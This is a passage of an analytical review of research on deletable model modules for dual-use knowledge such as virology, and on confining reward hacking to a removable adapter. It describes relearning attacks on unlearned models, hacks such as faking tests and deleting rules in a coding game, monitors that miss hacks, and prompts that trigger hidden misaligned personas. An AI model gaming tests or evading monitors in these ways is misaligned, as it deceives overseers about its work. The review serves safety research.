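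The ratio also doesn't measure how much virology text a model has in effect learned from. Halfway through training, the baseline has trained on half of the general text as well as half of the virology papers, and general text helps a model predict virology. A model trained on no virology papers can therefore have a ratio well above zero. The leakage ratio of Shilov and colleagues differs mainly in that it varies only the amount of forget data.

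The ratio falls much further after deletion in some fields than in others. With only the virology module left, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The published averages imply a ratio of about 0.7 for virology when that module is also deleted. Much of the general text teaches words and ideas that cybersecurity papers use, but little of it covers Lisp's syntax.

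### Deletion and an attack with half a million tokens

The main comparison is with filtering, which requires a separate training run for every combination of fields. Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one without any of the four fields and four with one field each. They then deleted modules from the 800-million-parameter model to produce the same five configurations.

They also tested low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources. An adapter leaves a trained weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. They first trained a core on text that excluded the four fields, then trained one adapter per field, each with about as many parameters as a module. Text from the four fields never changes the core, so deleting the adapters leaves a filtered model.

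The last method in the comparison, MaxEnt, is a form of post-hoc unlearning. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, proposed training the model on forget data to give every possible next token the same probability. Their loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U)\right] + L_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U) = \ln K - H(P_t)$$

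where *P<sub>t</sub>* is the model's prediction at position *t*, *U* is the uniform distribution over all *K* tokens, *H* is entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread), and α here sets the strength of unlearning. The second term is the ordinary loss on retain data.

Yuan and colleagues chose this target because a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing, predicts in roughly this way. They were wary of imitating a model retrained without the forget data because such models produce plausible but made-up answers. Another language model, which they used as a judge, classified 74 percent of one retrained model's answers to the forget questions as hallucinations. But if MaxEnt fully reached its target, the model would predict the forget data much worse than a filtered model, which can still predict many of the words from general patterns in English.

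To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed field, about 0.5 million tokens or 1.3 percent of the field's training text. The attack made up to 200 passes over this sample at a quarter of the original peak learning rate, and stopped when the loss on other text from the field no longer improved. The team kept the best loss reached, which favors the attacker because it excludes the effects of later overfitting.

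The table gives compute ratios for the 800-million-parameter models, averaged over the five configurations and three training runs.

| Method | General text | Retained fields | Removed fields | Removed fields after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| Modules | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

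MaxEnt looked like the most thorough method before the attack because it had the lowest ratio on the removed fields, but after the attack its ratio was by far the highest. The filtered models gained only 0.048 from the same text, so most of MaxEnt's gain of 0.447 must have come from knowledge it had suppressed.

The modules closely matched filtering after deletion, but the attack raised their ratio more. The gap grew from 0.013 to 0.052, and the 90 percent confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the modules as resisting the attack about as well as filtering. That description is reasonable when the modules are compared with MaxEnt, but the ablated model was measurably easier to restore than a filtered one. Adapters resisted the attack at least as well as filtering, which is expected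 because their core never trained on the removed fields.

The team found no such gap in a smaller experiment with 26-million-parameter models and children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable. The attack raised the ratio from 0.766 to 0.855 for the modules and from 0.780 to 0.870 for filtering. DEMix, which gives each topic a separate expert, had by far the lowest ratio on removed topics after the attack, at 0.302. But its ratio on general stories was only 0.248, so it had learned very little overall.

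### Updating the core without making it sufficient

Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In the 800-million-parameter model, they were frozen for only about half of the dual-use batches. The general weights therefore learned directly from about half the virology papers, yet deleting the virology module still left a model close to one trained on filtered data.

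This result is not what we would expect from the two-weight network described earlier, where a third of the answer survives the deletion of *a* when *b* is updated on half the examples. But that network was not trained on general text. In the real model, general text accounts for nearly all of the core's updates and may overwrite details that the core learns from the four fields. Absorption may also contribute. Roland and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

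They did vary how often the core learned from the removable topics in the models trained on children's stories:

| Share of topic batches that update the core | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Training the core on every batch made the model better at everything, including what it was supposed to lose. Deleting the module lowered the ratio to 0.89, and the attack then raised it to 0.97, close to full recovery. The initial drop means the model had come to depend on the module for part of an ability, even though the training text for that ability had updated the whole network.

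The sweep also suggests caution about the close match with filtering. When the core learned nothing from the removable topics, deletion left a ratio of 0.69, below the filtered model's 0.78. That core can't have learned more about the topics than the filtered model, but it was also worse at general stories (0.90 compared with 0.96), which probably explains some of the difference. In the main story experiment, where 30 percent of topic batches updated the core, the ratio was 0.77. Leakage into the core and general damage could have canceled out to produce this match. If the same happened at 800 million parameters, it would help explain why the modules matched filtering after deletion but recovered more under attack.

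A record of which parameters training updated therefore doesn't show which ones an ability depends on. Finding out what a model can do without the module requires testing the finished model. The core of the 800-million-parameter model learned from virology papers but is much worse at virology without the module than with it. A filtered model trained on no virology papers still predicts virology fairly well.

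General abilities can also come to depend on the modules, as they did when Ghosal and colleagues tried plain gradient masking. In the story models, when a random module ran on every batch of general text, deleting all the modules lowered the ratio on general stories to 0.79. When no module ran on general text, the ratio was 0.98 without modules but 0.87 with one switched on. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 with or without a module.

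### Turning a module up gradually

A developer can also keep a module at partial strength. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number *t* between 0 and 1:

$$h(x) = \text{core}(x) + t \cdot \text{module}(x)$$

As *t* increased from 0 to 1, performance on that field rose steadily from its level after deletion to about the baseline level. For virology, the ratio reached about 0.98. Performance on general text stayed flat, so the module's contribution could be adjusted without affecting the core.

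This shows that the full ability depends on the module's output, but not that the module stores the knowledge. In the earlier hypothetical model with 785 facts, turning up the shared weight *g* would restore every answer just as smoothly, even though other weights store the facts. The recovery test is better evidence, because if the modules only switched on knowledge stored elsewhere, brief fine-tuning should have restored the removed fields almost completely, as it did after MaxEnt.

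The team also measured the loss on individual words. In a sentence about a herpes virus, deleting the virology module raised the loss mainly on terms such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed it on ordinary words. So the damage wasn't indiscriminate in these examples, which the team chose as illustrations. But MaxEnt produced the same pattern, so this test can't distinguish removal from suppression either.

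The modules also worked in combinations not used in training. The virology ratio was 0.985 with only the virology module on and 0.948 with all four on. Adding all four adapters together lowered the virology ratio more, from 0.951 to 0.780. In theory, four modules give a developer 16 versions of the model from one training run, though the general-text ratio also fell from 0.960 to 0.902 with all four modules on.

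### Half the labels missing

The adapters did as well as the modules when every batch had a correct label. They did much worse when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and the adapter method both treated the unlabeled text as general text, so their cores learned from it. For this test, the team also made the modules much smaller, each 1.25 percent as wide as the baseline's MLP blocks.

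| Method | General text | Removed fields | Removed fields after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Adapters | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

The attack reduced the modules' advantage over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. In the team's experiments on model size, a 400-million-parameter model filtered with complete labels rose by the same 0.16 under attack, from 0.50 to 0.66, on three of the four fields. A model of this size can therefore learn about that much from the attack text, so the gain is not good evidence that knowledge remained hidden after removal. The filtered model with missing labels gained nothing because it had already trained on about 10 million unlabeled tokens from each field.

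The modules' general-text ratio was 0.03 lower than filtering's, which seems too small to explain the 0.25 difference on the removed fields. The experiment supports modules over filtering when labels are scarce, but the team hid labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology discussed in informal language. A module never trained on labeled examples of such text may absorb it less well. Roland and colleagues list errors of this sort as a subject for future research.

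### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team then trained models of seven sizes, with about 20 tokens of general text per parameter and the four fields always adding 1 percent. They report the version of each model that kept virology, so the removed fields here are Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity. (Roland and colleagues describe the trend as one for virology in their summary, but the figure for 800 million parameters matches the average of the other three fields.)

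| Parameters | Attack text as share of a field's training text | Filtering, before and after attack | Modules, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 22% | 0.665, 1.051 | 0.704, 1.089 |
| 100 million | 10% | 0.581, 0.945 | 0.599, 0.987 |
| 200 million | 5.2% | 0.540, 0.787 | 0.567, 0.843 |
| 400 million | 2.6% | 0.500, 0.661 | 0.517, 0.719 |
| 800 million | 1.3% | 0.491, 0.579 | 0.494, 0.613 |
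| 2 billion | 0.5% | 0.427, 0.474 | 0.434, 0.502 |
| 5 billion | 0.2% | 0.419, 0.449 | 0.420, 0.448 |

Adapters showed nearly the same trend. The results up to 800 million parameters are averages of three training runs, but those for 2 and 5 billion come from single runs, so small differences between methods at those sizes could be due to chance.

The pre-attack ratios fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, which a filtered model also learns, while large models also learn more about each specific field, which a filtered model misses.

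*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found a similar trend when filtering medicine out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing medical documents made training on medicine about 30 times less efficient, and removing individual medical tokens made it 7,000 times less efficient. This measure differs from the compute ratio, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But it involves no recovery attack, so the design of Roland and colleagues' attack can't be the only reason the effect of filtering grows with model size.

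The trend is measured against a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones in absolute terms. At 5 billion parameters, a ratio of 0.42 means that the ablated model does as well as a baseline of the same size trained on about 42 billion tokens. For someone worried about what a model can do, this absolute ability matters more than the gap between the model and the baseline.

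At 5 billion parameters, the modules had an unusually high ratio of 1.506 on virology, the retained field, compared with 1.018 at 2 billion and 1.006 for filtering at 5 billion. The team attributes this to a change in how they combined gradients. Large models are usually trained by adding up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller module runs, all the batches in an update followed the same routing, but at 5 billion each batch had its own, and the code kept gradients from general text out of the modules.

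The earlier procedure had weakened the modules, so the team had raised a training setting that strengthened them. They did not lower it for the 5-billion-parameter run. In a comparison at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised the ratio for retained fields from 0.75 to 1.11 but changed the ratio for removed fields only from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly therefore probably doesn't explain the low ratios on the removed fields, though the check was a single run at a much smaller size.

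### What a fixed budget can detect

The attack used the same half million tokens at every model size, while the training text for each field grew about a hundredfold. At 50 million parameters, the attack text was more than a fifth as large as the baseline's training text on the field, and repeated training on it took even the filtered model past the baseline. At 5 billion, it was only 0.2 percent as large and was unlikely to have the same effect. Some of the fall in the ratio after attack, from above 1 to 0.45, must therefore come from the shrinking relative size of the attack text. For this reason, Roland and colleagues expected the ratio after attack to approach the ratio before it.

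A fixed budget is still a reasonable model of an attacker who has only a small collection of papers, because that collection doesn't grow when a developer trains a larger model, but not of one who can download a public archive. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens, nearly 600 times the fixed budget, to attack their filtered models, which still resisted. Nobody has tested the modules with that many tokens.

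Comparing modules with filtering at each size is safer than tracking either method across sizes, because both models get the same attack. After the attack, the modules' ratio was at most 0.06 above filtering's, and the difference disappeared at 5 billion parameters. That last result could simply mean the attack was weak, since an attack that barely changes either model would leave them about as similar as before.

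MaxEnt gives some protection against this problem at 800 million parameters, where its recovery shows that the attack can expose suppressed knowledge. The experiments on model size didn't include MaxEnt, so they lack this check at 5 billion. A follow-up experiment could add it and keep the attack at 1.3 percent of each field's text, which would take about 3.3 million tokens at 5 billion parameters. Counting the steps each model needs to reach a set loss, as in the biology experiment, would also show whether the ablated model relearns faster than the filtered one before both level off.

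### Not yet in a finished product

Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect using it in production would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the models could carry out tasks in the removed fields.

Commercial models go through further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team doesn't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. For example, if a developer fine-tuned the whole network on conversations that included questions about viruses, the core might learn some of what the virology module was supposed to hold.

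Some evidence on this stage of training comes from filtered models. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, so lacking medical knowledge did not stop them from recognizing which questions to refuse. But a filtered model has no module that a developer might later switch on, and nobody has yet shown how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions while keeping its modules removable.

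## Reward hacking confined to an adapter

Roland and colleagues built removable modules for knowledge. Ward and colleagues tried to do the same for a behavior, cheating during reinforcement learning. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the program has a loophole, training also reinforces attempts that exploit it. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

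If developers subtract points from attempts that a monitor flags as suspicious, the hacks it misses remain the easiest way to a high score. Ward and colleagues instead use the flags only to decide which parameters learn from each attempt, and leave the scores unchanged. After training, they delete the parameters that learned from the flagged attempts.

### An arithmetic game with loopholes

The main experiment uses Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a game from *Countdown-Code* by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026). The model receives numbers and has to combine them to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it might have to reach 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It writes its answer in one file and returns a second file with the test that checks the answer. An attempt scores 1 if the returned answer passes the returned test.

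The model can therefore replace the test with one that always passes. It can also delete the rule that each number be used once, or swap the problem for an easier one. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as a hack if

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

where the proxy reward comes from the returned test and the true reward from the original problem. Training uses only the proxy reward, but the true one is cheap to compute, so researchers can count every hack. The monitor in this experiment catches all fake tests and nothing else.

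### Two adapters on a frozen model

Ward and colleagues freeze the original weights and add two small blocks of 64 neurons to the MLP in every layer:

$$\text{output}(x) = \text{MLP}(x) + g_{\text{kept}}(x) + g_{\text{removable}}(x)$$

The blocks of each type form an adapter. Together the two adapters increase the model's parameter count by about 0.7 percent. The designated parameters are those in the removable adapter.

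| Attempt | Adapters that run | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Removable, with the gradient doubled |
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Separate task | Kept | Kept |

The doubling makes up for the update that the kept adapter misses. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

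The scoring needs a similar correction. The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest success each score 1, and one failure scores 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest success is 0.25 above it and the failure 0.75 below. The kept adapter learns only from the honest success and the failure, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. Ward and colleagues therefore leave flagged attempts out of the average, which becomes 0.5, and the two remaining attempts count equally in opposite directions.

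The separate task consists of programming puzzles with no loophole. The model trains on them in the form that developers would deploy, with only the kept adapter on. This kind of training made little difference in the arithmetic game, but without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six smaller experiments.

The adapters have their own neurons because the more common low-rank adapters confined the behavior less well. Ward and colleagues explain this with a limiting case, in which each adapter is a full matrix added to the same weights, *W* + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>. The loss depends only on the sum, so

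$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

for every unflagged attempt. Both adapters then learn the same thing from it, like the two weights in the network that predicts *a* + *b*. With separate neurons, the update to an adapter's output weights also depends on how active its own neurons are. If the removable adapter's neurons already respond to hacks, it can learn more than the kept adapter from a hack that nobody flagged.

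### Running each part alone

During training, Ward and colleagues tested the model with both adapters on, with only the kept one, and with only the removable one. Comparing the three gives more information than only deleting the removable adapter. If the model hacks with either adapter alone, both have learned to do it. If it hacks only with both on, the behavior depends on the two together.

They report that the hacking was entirely confined to the removable adapter by the end of training. The table gives hack rates in the arithmetic game.

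| Model | Attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty for flagged hacks | about 26%, by removing the rule on numbers |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| Routing, both adapters on | up to 38%, with fake tests |
| Routing, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The model trained with the penalty never faked a test, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought it honest. The run without routing, the most useful control, used the same adapters and deletion but still hacked on about 22 percent of attempts, so deleting an adapter of this size does not by itself stop the hacking. General damage to the model doesn't explain the low rate after routing either, because the deployed model solved about 16 percentage points more problems on a version of the game with no loopholes than it did before reinforcement learning.

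The removable adapter learned reward hacking that extended beyond the arithmetic game. Ward and colleagues tested the model on LeetCode programming problems in a similar format with editable tests. The model hacked on 39.6 percent of attempts with both adapters on and 9.9 percent with only the kept one, compared with 11.5 percent before reinforcement learning. In most of these hacks, the model wrote the expected answers directly into the solution, which is impossible in the arithmetic game.

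The transfer was limited, however. In four of five other prompt variants, the model with both adapters on hacked about as often as the original model, so there was no added hacking for the deletion to remove. The low hacking rate on LeetCode problems after deletion is also not fully independent evidence, because the kept adapter was separately trained on puzzles from the same source.

### What the frozen weights already held

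The 4.7 percent in the table comes from an earlier stage of training. Following Khalifa and colleagues, Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which were hacks. They then froze the resulting weights, which deleting an adapter does not change.

This preparatory fine-tuning greatly affects what the adapter could have stored. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the game with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack, and Qwen3-8B did not. After the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B hacked on more than 80 percent of attempts at its peak. The few hacks in the fine-tuning data also seem to influence which type of hack a model adopts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those hacks almost always hacked by changing the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that was not trained on them changed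 the target number.

In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, the frozen model already faked tests in 2 percent of its attempts. The removable adapter may therefore have made an existing routine much more frequent without storing it. The shared weight *g* in the model with 785 facts similarly controls answers stored elsewhere. In Cloud and colleagues' terms, the adapter would then hold a disposition to cheat, while the capability remains in the frozen weights. Removing the disposition may be enough for a developer who wants an honest model.

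Deletion cannot explain why the final rate of 1.6 percent is lower than the original 4.7 percent. The deployed model consists of the frozen weights and the kept adapter, and switching off the kept adapter too would return the rate to 4.7 percent. The kept adapter must therefore be suppressing a tendency that is still in the frozen weights. This suppression is harmless if nobody tampers with the model.

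A simple hypothetical model shows why such rates don't reveal where a behavior is stored. Suppose the frozen weights and each adapter contribute to a score *s*, and the model hacks with probability

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = s_{\text{frozen}} + s_{\text{kept}} + s_{\text{removable}}$$

Log-odds contributions of −3.0 from the frozen weights, −1.1 from the kept adapter and 3.6 from the other adapter roughly reproduce the measured rates of 4.7 percent for the frozen weights alone, 38 percent with both adapters, and 1.6 percent with only the kept one. But the kept adapter's −1.1 could be the sum of two things it learned, such as a tendency to hack worth 1.0 and a restraint worth −2.1. The three rates would be the same either way. If a prompt or some fine-tuning canceled the restraint, the model with only the kept adapter would hack 12 percent of the time, compared with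 4.7 percent if that adapter had learned neither.

### Hacks that the monitor missed

In the arithmetic game, the types of hack the monitor missed did not become more common during training with routing, so nearly all the hacking the model learned was flagged. The masks prevented the kept adapter from learning it. The experiment shows that routing works for flagged hacks, but it hardly tests whether the removable adapter also captures unflagged ones.

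Six smaller experiments are more informative, because in some of them the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training. They use a model with 135 million parameters and very simple tasks. In one, the model answers questions about objects and earns extra points for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to answers about color. The monitor misses "A banana is indeed yellow" but catches "A banana is actually yellow". With a reward penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. With routing, it learned both forms, and deleting the removable adapter suppressed both.

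This generalization can fail. In a similar task with addition problems, the monitor caught answers with "indeed" and missed those with only the other three words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, the deployed model hacked about 60 percent of the time. Before training, about four fifths of the model's hacks in this task contained "indeed", so the monitor probably missed most hacks after the swap. In two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of hacks after the swap, the deployed model's hack rate stayed near zero in most cases.

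Random gaps in the monitor's detection did less harm. When Ward and colleagues made it miss up to 90 percent of the hacks it could normally detect, chosen at random, routing often still reduced hacking considerably. A small random sample of a common hack may be enough to train the removable adapter, but if the monitor misses the main type of hack, the adapter has little to learn from. This difference is discouraging for real monitors, whose errors are unlikely to be random.

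### Asking a larger model to cheat

Ward and colleagues also tested routing on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. This time they fine-tuned the model on recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. The recordings come from *Terminal Wrench* by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), which contains 331 tasks with exploitable tests, along with 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate attempts by three leading models.

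Half of the training recordings were hacks, and Ward and colleagues labeled a random fifth of these. The labeled hacks updated only the removable adapter. Almost all the other recordings updated both adapters, although about 44 percent of them were also hacks. Ward and colleagues then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a long prompt telling it to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. Another language model judged which attempts were hacks.

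| Model | Hack rate when prompted to hack |
|---|---|
| Routing, removable adapter deleted | 0% |
| Untrained | about 30% |
| Trained with all hacks filtered out | about 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 80% |

The model trained with routing solved about as many tasks legitimately as the filtered model did. Ward and colleagues read some of its attempts and found that it tried to solve the task honestly in all of them. The difference from the run without routing is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

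But each method had only one training run, and the test with the prompt allowed one attempt per task. With no hacks in 99 attempts, this model's true hack rate is probably below 3 percent, but a second training run might have produced a model with a different rate. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. These included the two adapters without routing, which also solved more tasks than the routed model. The case for routing at this size therefore depends on the results with the prompt.

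The routed model's rate of zero is also too low for a model that simply never learned to hack from the recordings. The filtered model is the reference for that case, and it hacked about 30 percent of the time when told to, as did the untrained model. The frozen weights evidently let the model find and use such loopholes on request, and the routed model still contains those weights, so something in the kept adapter must be preventing this. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring the instruction may not be desirable, and they present the result only as evidence that routing can reduce a tendency.

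One possible cause is that the kept adapter learned, on honest recordings, to counteract the removable one, the kind of interaction that worried Cloud and colleagues. After deletion, only the counteracting effect would remain, and part of the impressive result would come from that effect, which further training might remove. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### How much one prompt can show

The prompt was a demanding choice because Bercovich and colleagues had originally used it to obtain the hacks, although Ward and colleagues removed it from the training recordings. If any request could bring back behavior learned from those hacks, this one seems a good candidate. But it is only one prompt, and a behavior can depend on details that testers would not think to vary.

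Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that testing a model with a few standard prompts can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and programming answers with hidden security flaws. Training only on such flawed code can make a model misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. When flawed code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, like the code in its training data, 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned.

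An instruction opposite to the one used in training can also trigger the trained behavior. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to take on Hitler's persona when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona nearly disappeared without the instruction, but it often came back when they told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

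These models had no removable adapter, so the results don't show that routing has the same weakness. The arithmetic tests also avoid part of the problem because they used the same kind of prompt as the training. But a wider search would be worthwhile for the 32-billion-parameter model. Testers could vary the prompt's format and wording, or begin the model's answer with the first lines of a hack and see whether the model continues it.

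### Three explanations for a clean adapter

Even if the kept adapter learned little about hacking, the removable one may not have drawn that learning away from it. Ward and colleagues describe three mechanisms that could prevent the kept adapter from learning unflagged hacks.

The simplest explanation is that the model rarely tries the other types of hack. A model that already gets full marks by faking the test gains little from another hack, so training doesn't reinforce the other types. This fits the arithmetic game well, but it can't explain the results for the larger model, whose recordings contained unlabeled hacks whatever the model did, or for the small tasks in which the model kept producing unflagged hacks.

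Inoculation works by shrinking the error signal. When a model learns to predict a token, the error signal for that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the removable adapter has raised the probability of the next token in a hack from 0.1 to 0.9. The signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, leaving less error to drive updates to all parameters, including those of the kept adapter.

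Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, show that this can work without any routing. They first train an adapter on examples of an unwanted trait and freeze it. They then train a second adapter, with the first attached, on data that show both the unwanted trait and a useful one, and discard the first adapter afterward. In one test, every training answer was in French and encoded with a cipher. The second adapter learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher.

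The frozen adapter's weights don't change, so it can't absorb anything from the mixed data. A model can therefore be free of the unwanted behavior after the adapter is deleted even if the adapter absorbed nothing. Across nine such tests, Riché and colleagues found that their adapters suppressed unwanted traits well on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were than existing methods.

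In inoculation, developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the hack, then leave it out when they use the model. Inoculation worked less well than routing in the arithmetic game. But when Ward and colleagues changed the game so that only half of the problems allowed hacks, it did as well as routing on both hacking and honest performance. The inoculated model had no designated parameters to delete, so a low hack rate is possible without confining the behavior to particular parameters.

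Absorption would instead give the kept adapter a smaller share of the remaining learning. The evidence for this is weak, because Ward and colleagues did not see the clear separation of gradient norms that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

Routing beat a frozen inoculation adapter in the test with 32 billion parameters, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't establish absorption. The frozen adapter had learned only from the labeled hacks, while the routed one kept learning from the unlabeled ones and may simply have become better at inoculation. Freezing the removable adapter halfway through a routed run would help distinguish absorption from better inoculation. If the kept adapter then began to learn unlabeled hacks, the removable adapter's continued learning must have been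 helping to prevent this. Researchers could then check whether the error signal had grown or only its division between the adapters had changed.

### No retraining after deletion

Ward and colleagues did not run a relearning attack on any of their models after deletion, and they did not probe the kept adapter. The experiments therefore support the claim that deletion removed the hacking that reinforcement learning added in the arithmetic game, but they do not show whether the kept adapter lacks the behavior or how easily someone could restore it.

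A relearning attack that repeats the reinforcement learning could give a misleading result, because the model can learn a hack only after trying it. At a hack rate of 4.7 percent, a group of 16 attempts has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one hack. At 1.6 percent, the chance is 23 percent. The deployed model would probably relearn more slowly than the original just because it tries hacks less often, even if its kept adapter had learned a lot about them.

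Fine-tuning on a fixed set of recorded hacks would avoid this problem, since every model would see the same examples. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, the model trained with all hacks filtered out is a suitable reference. If the routed model took as many steps as the filtered one to reach a given hack rate on new tasks, that would be good evidence that its kept adapter had learned little from the unlabeled hacks. When told to hack, the routed model starts at a rate of 0 percent and the filtered one at about 30 percent, so researchers would also have to check that the routed model's extra restraint did not cause a slow start.
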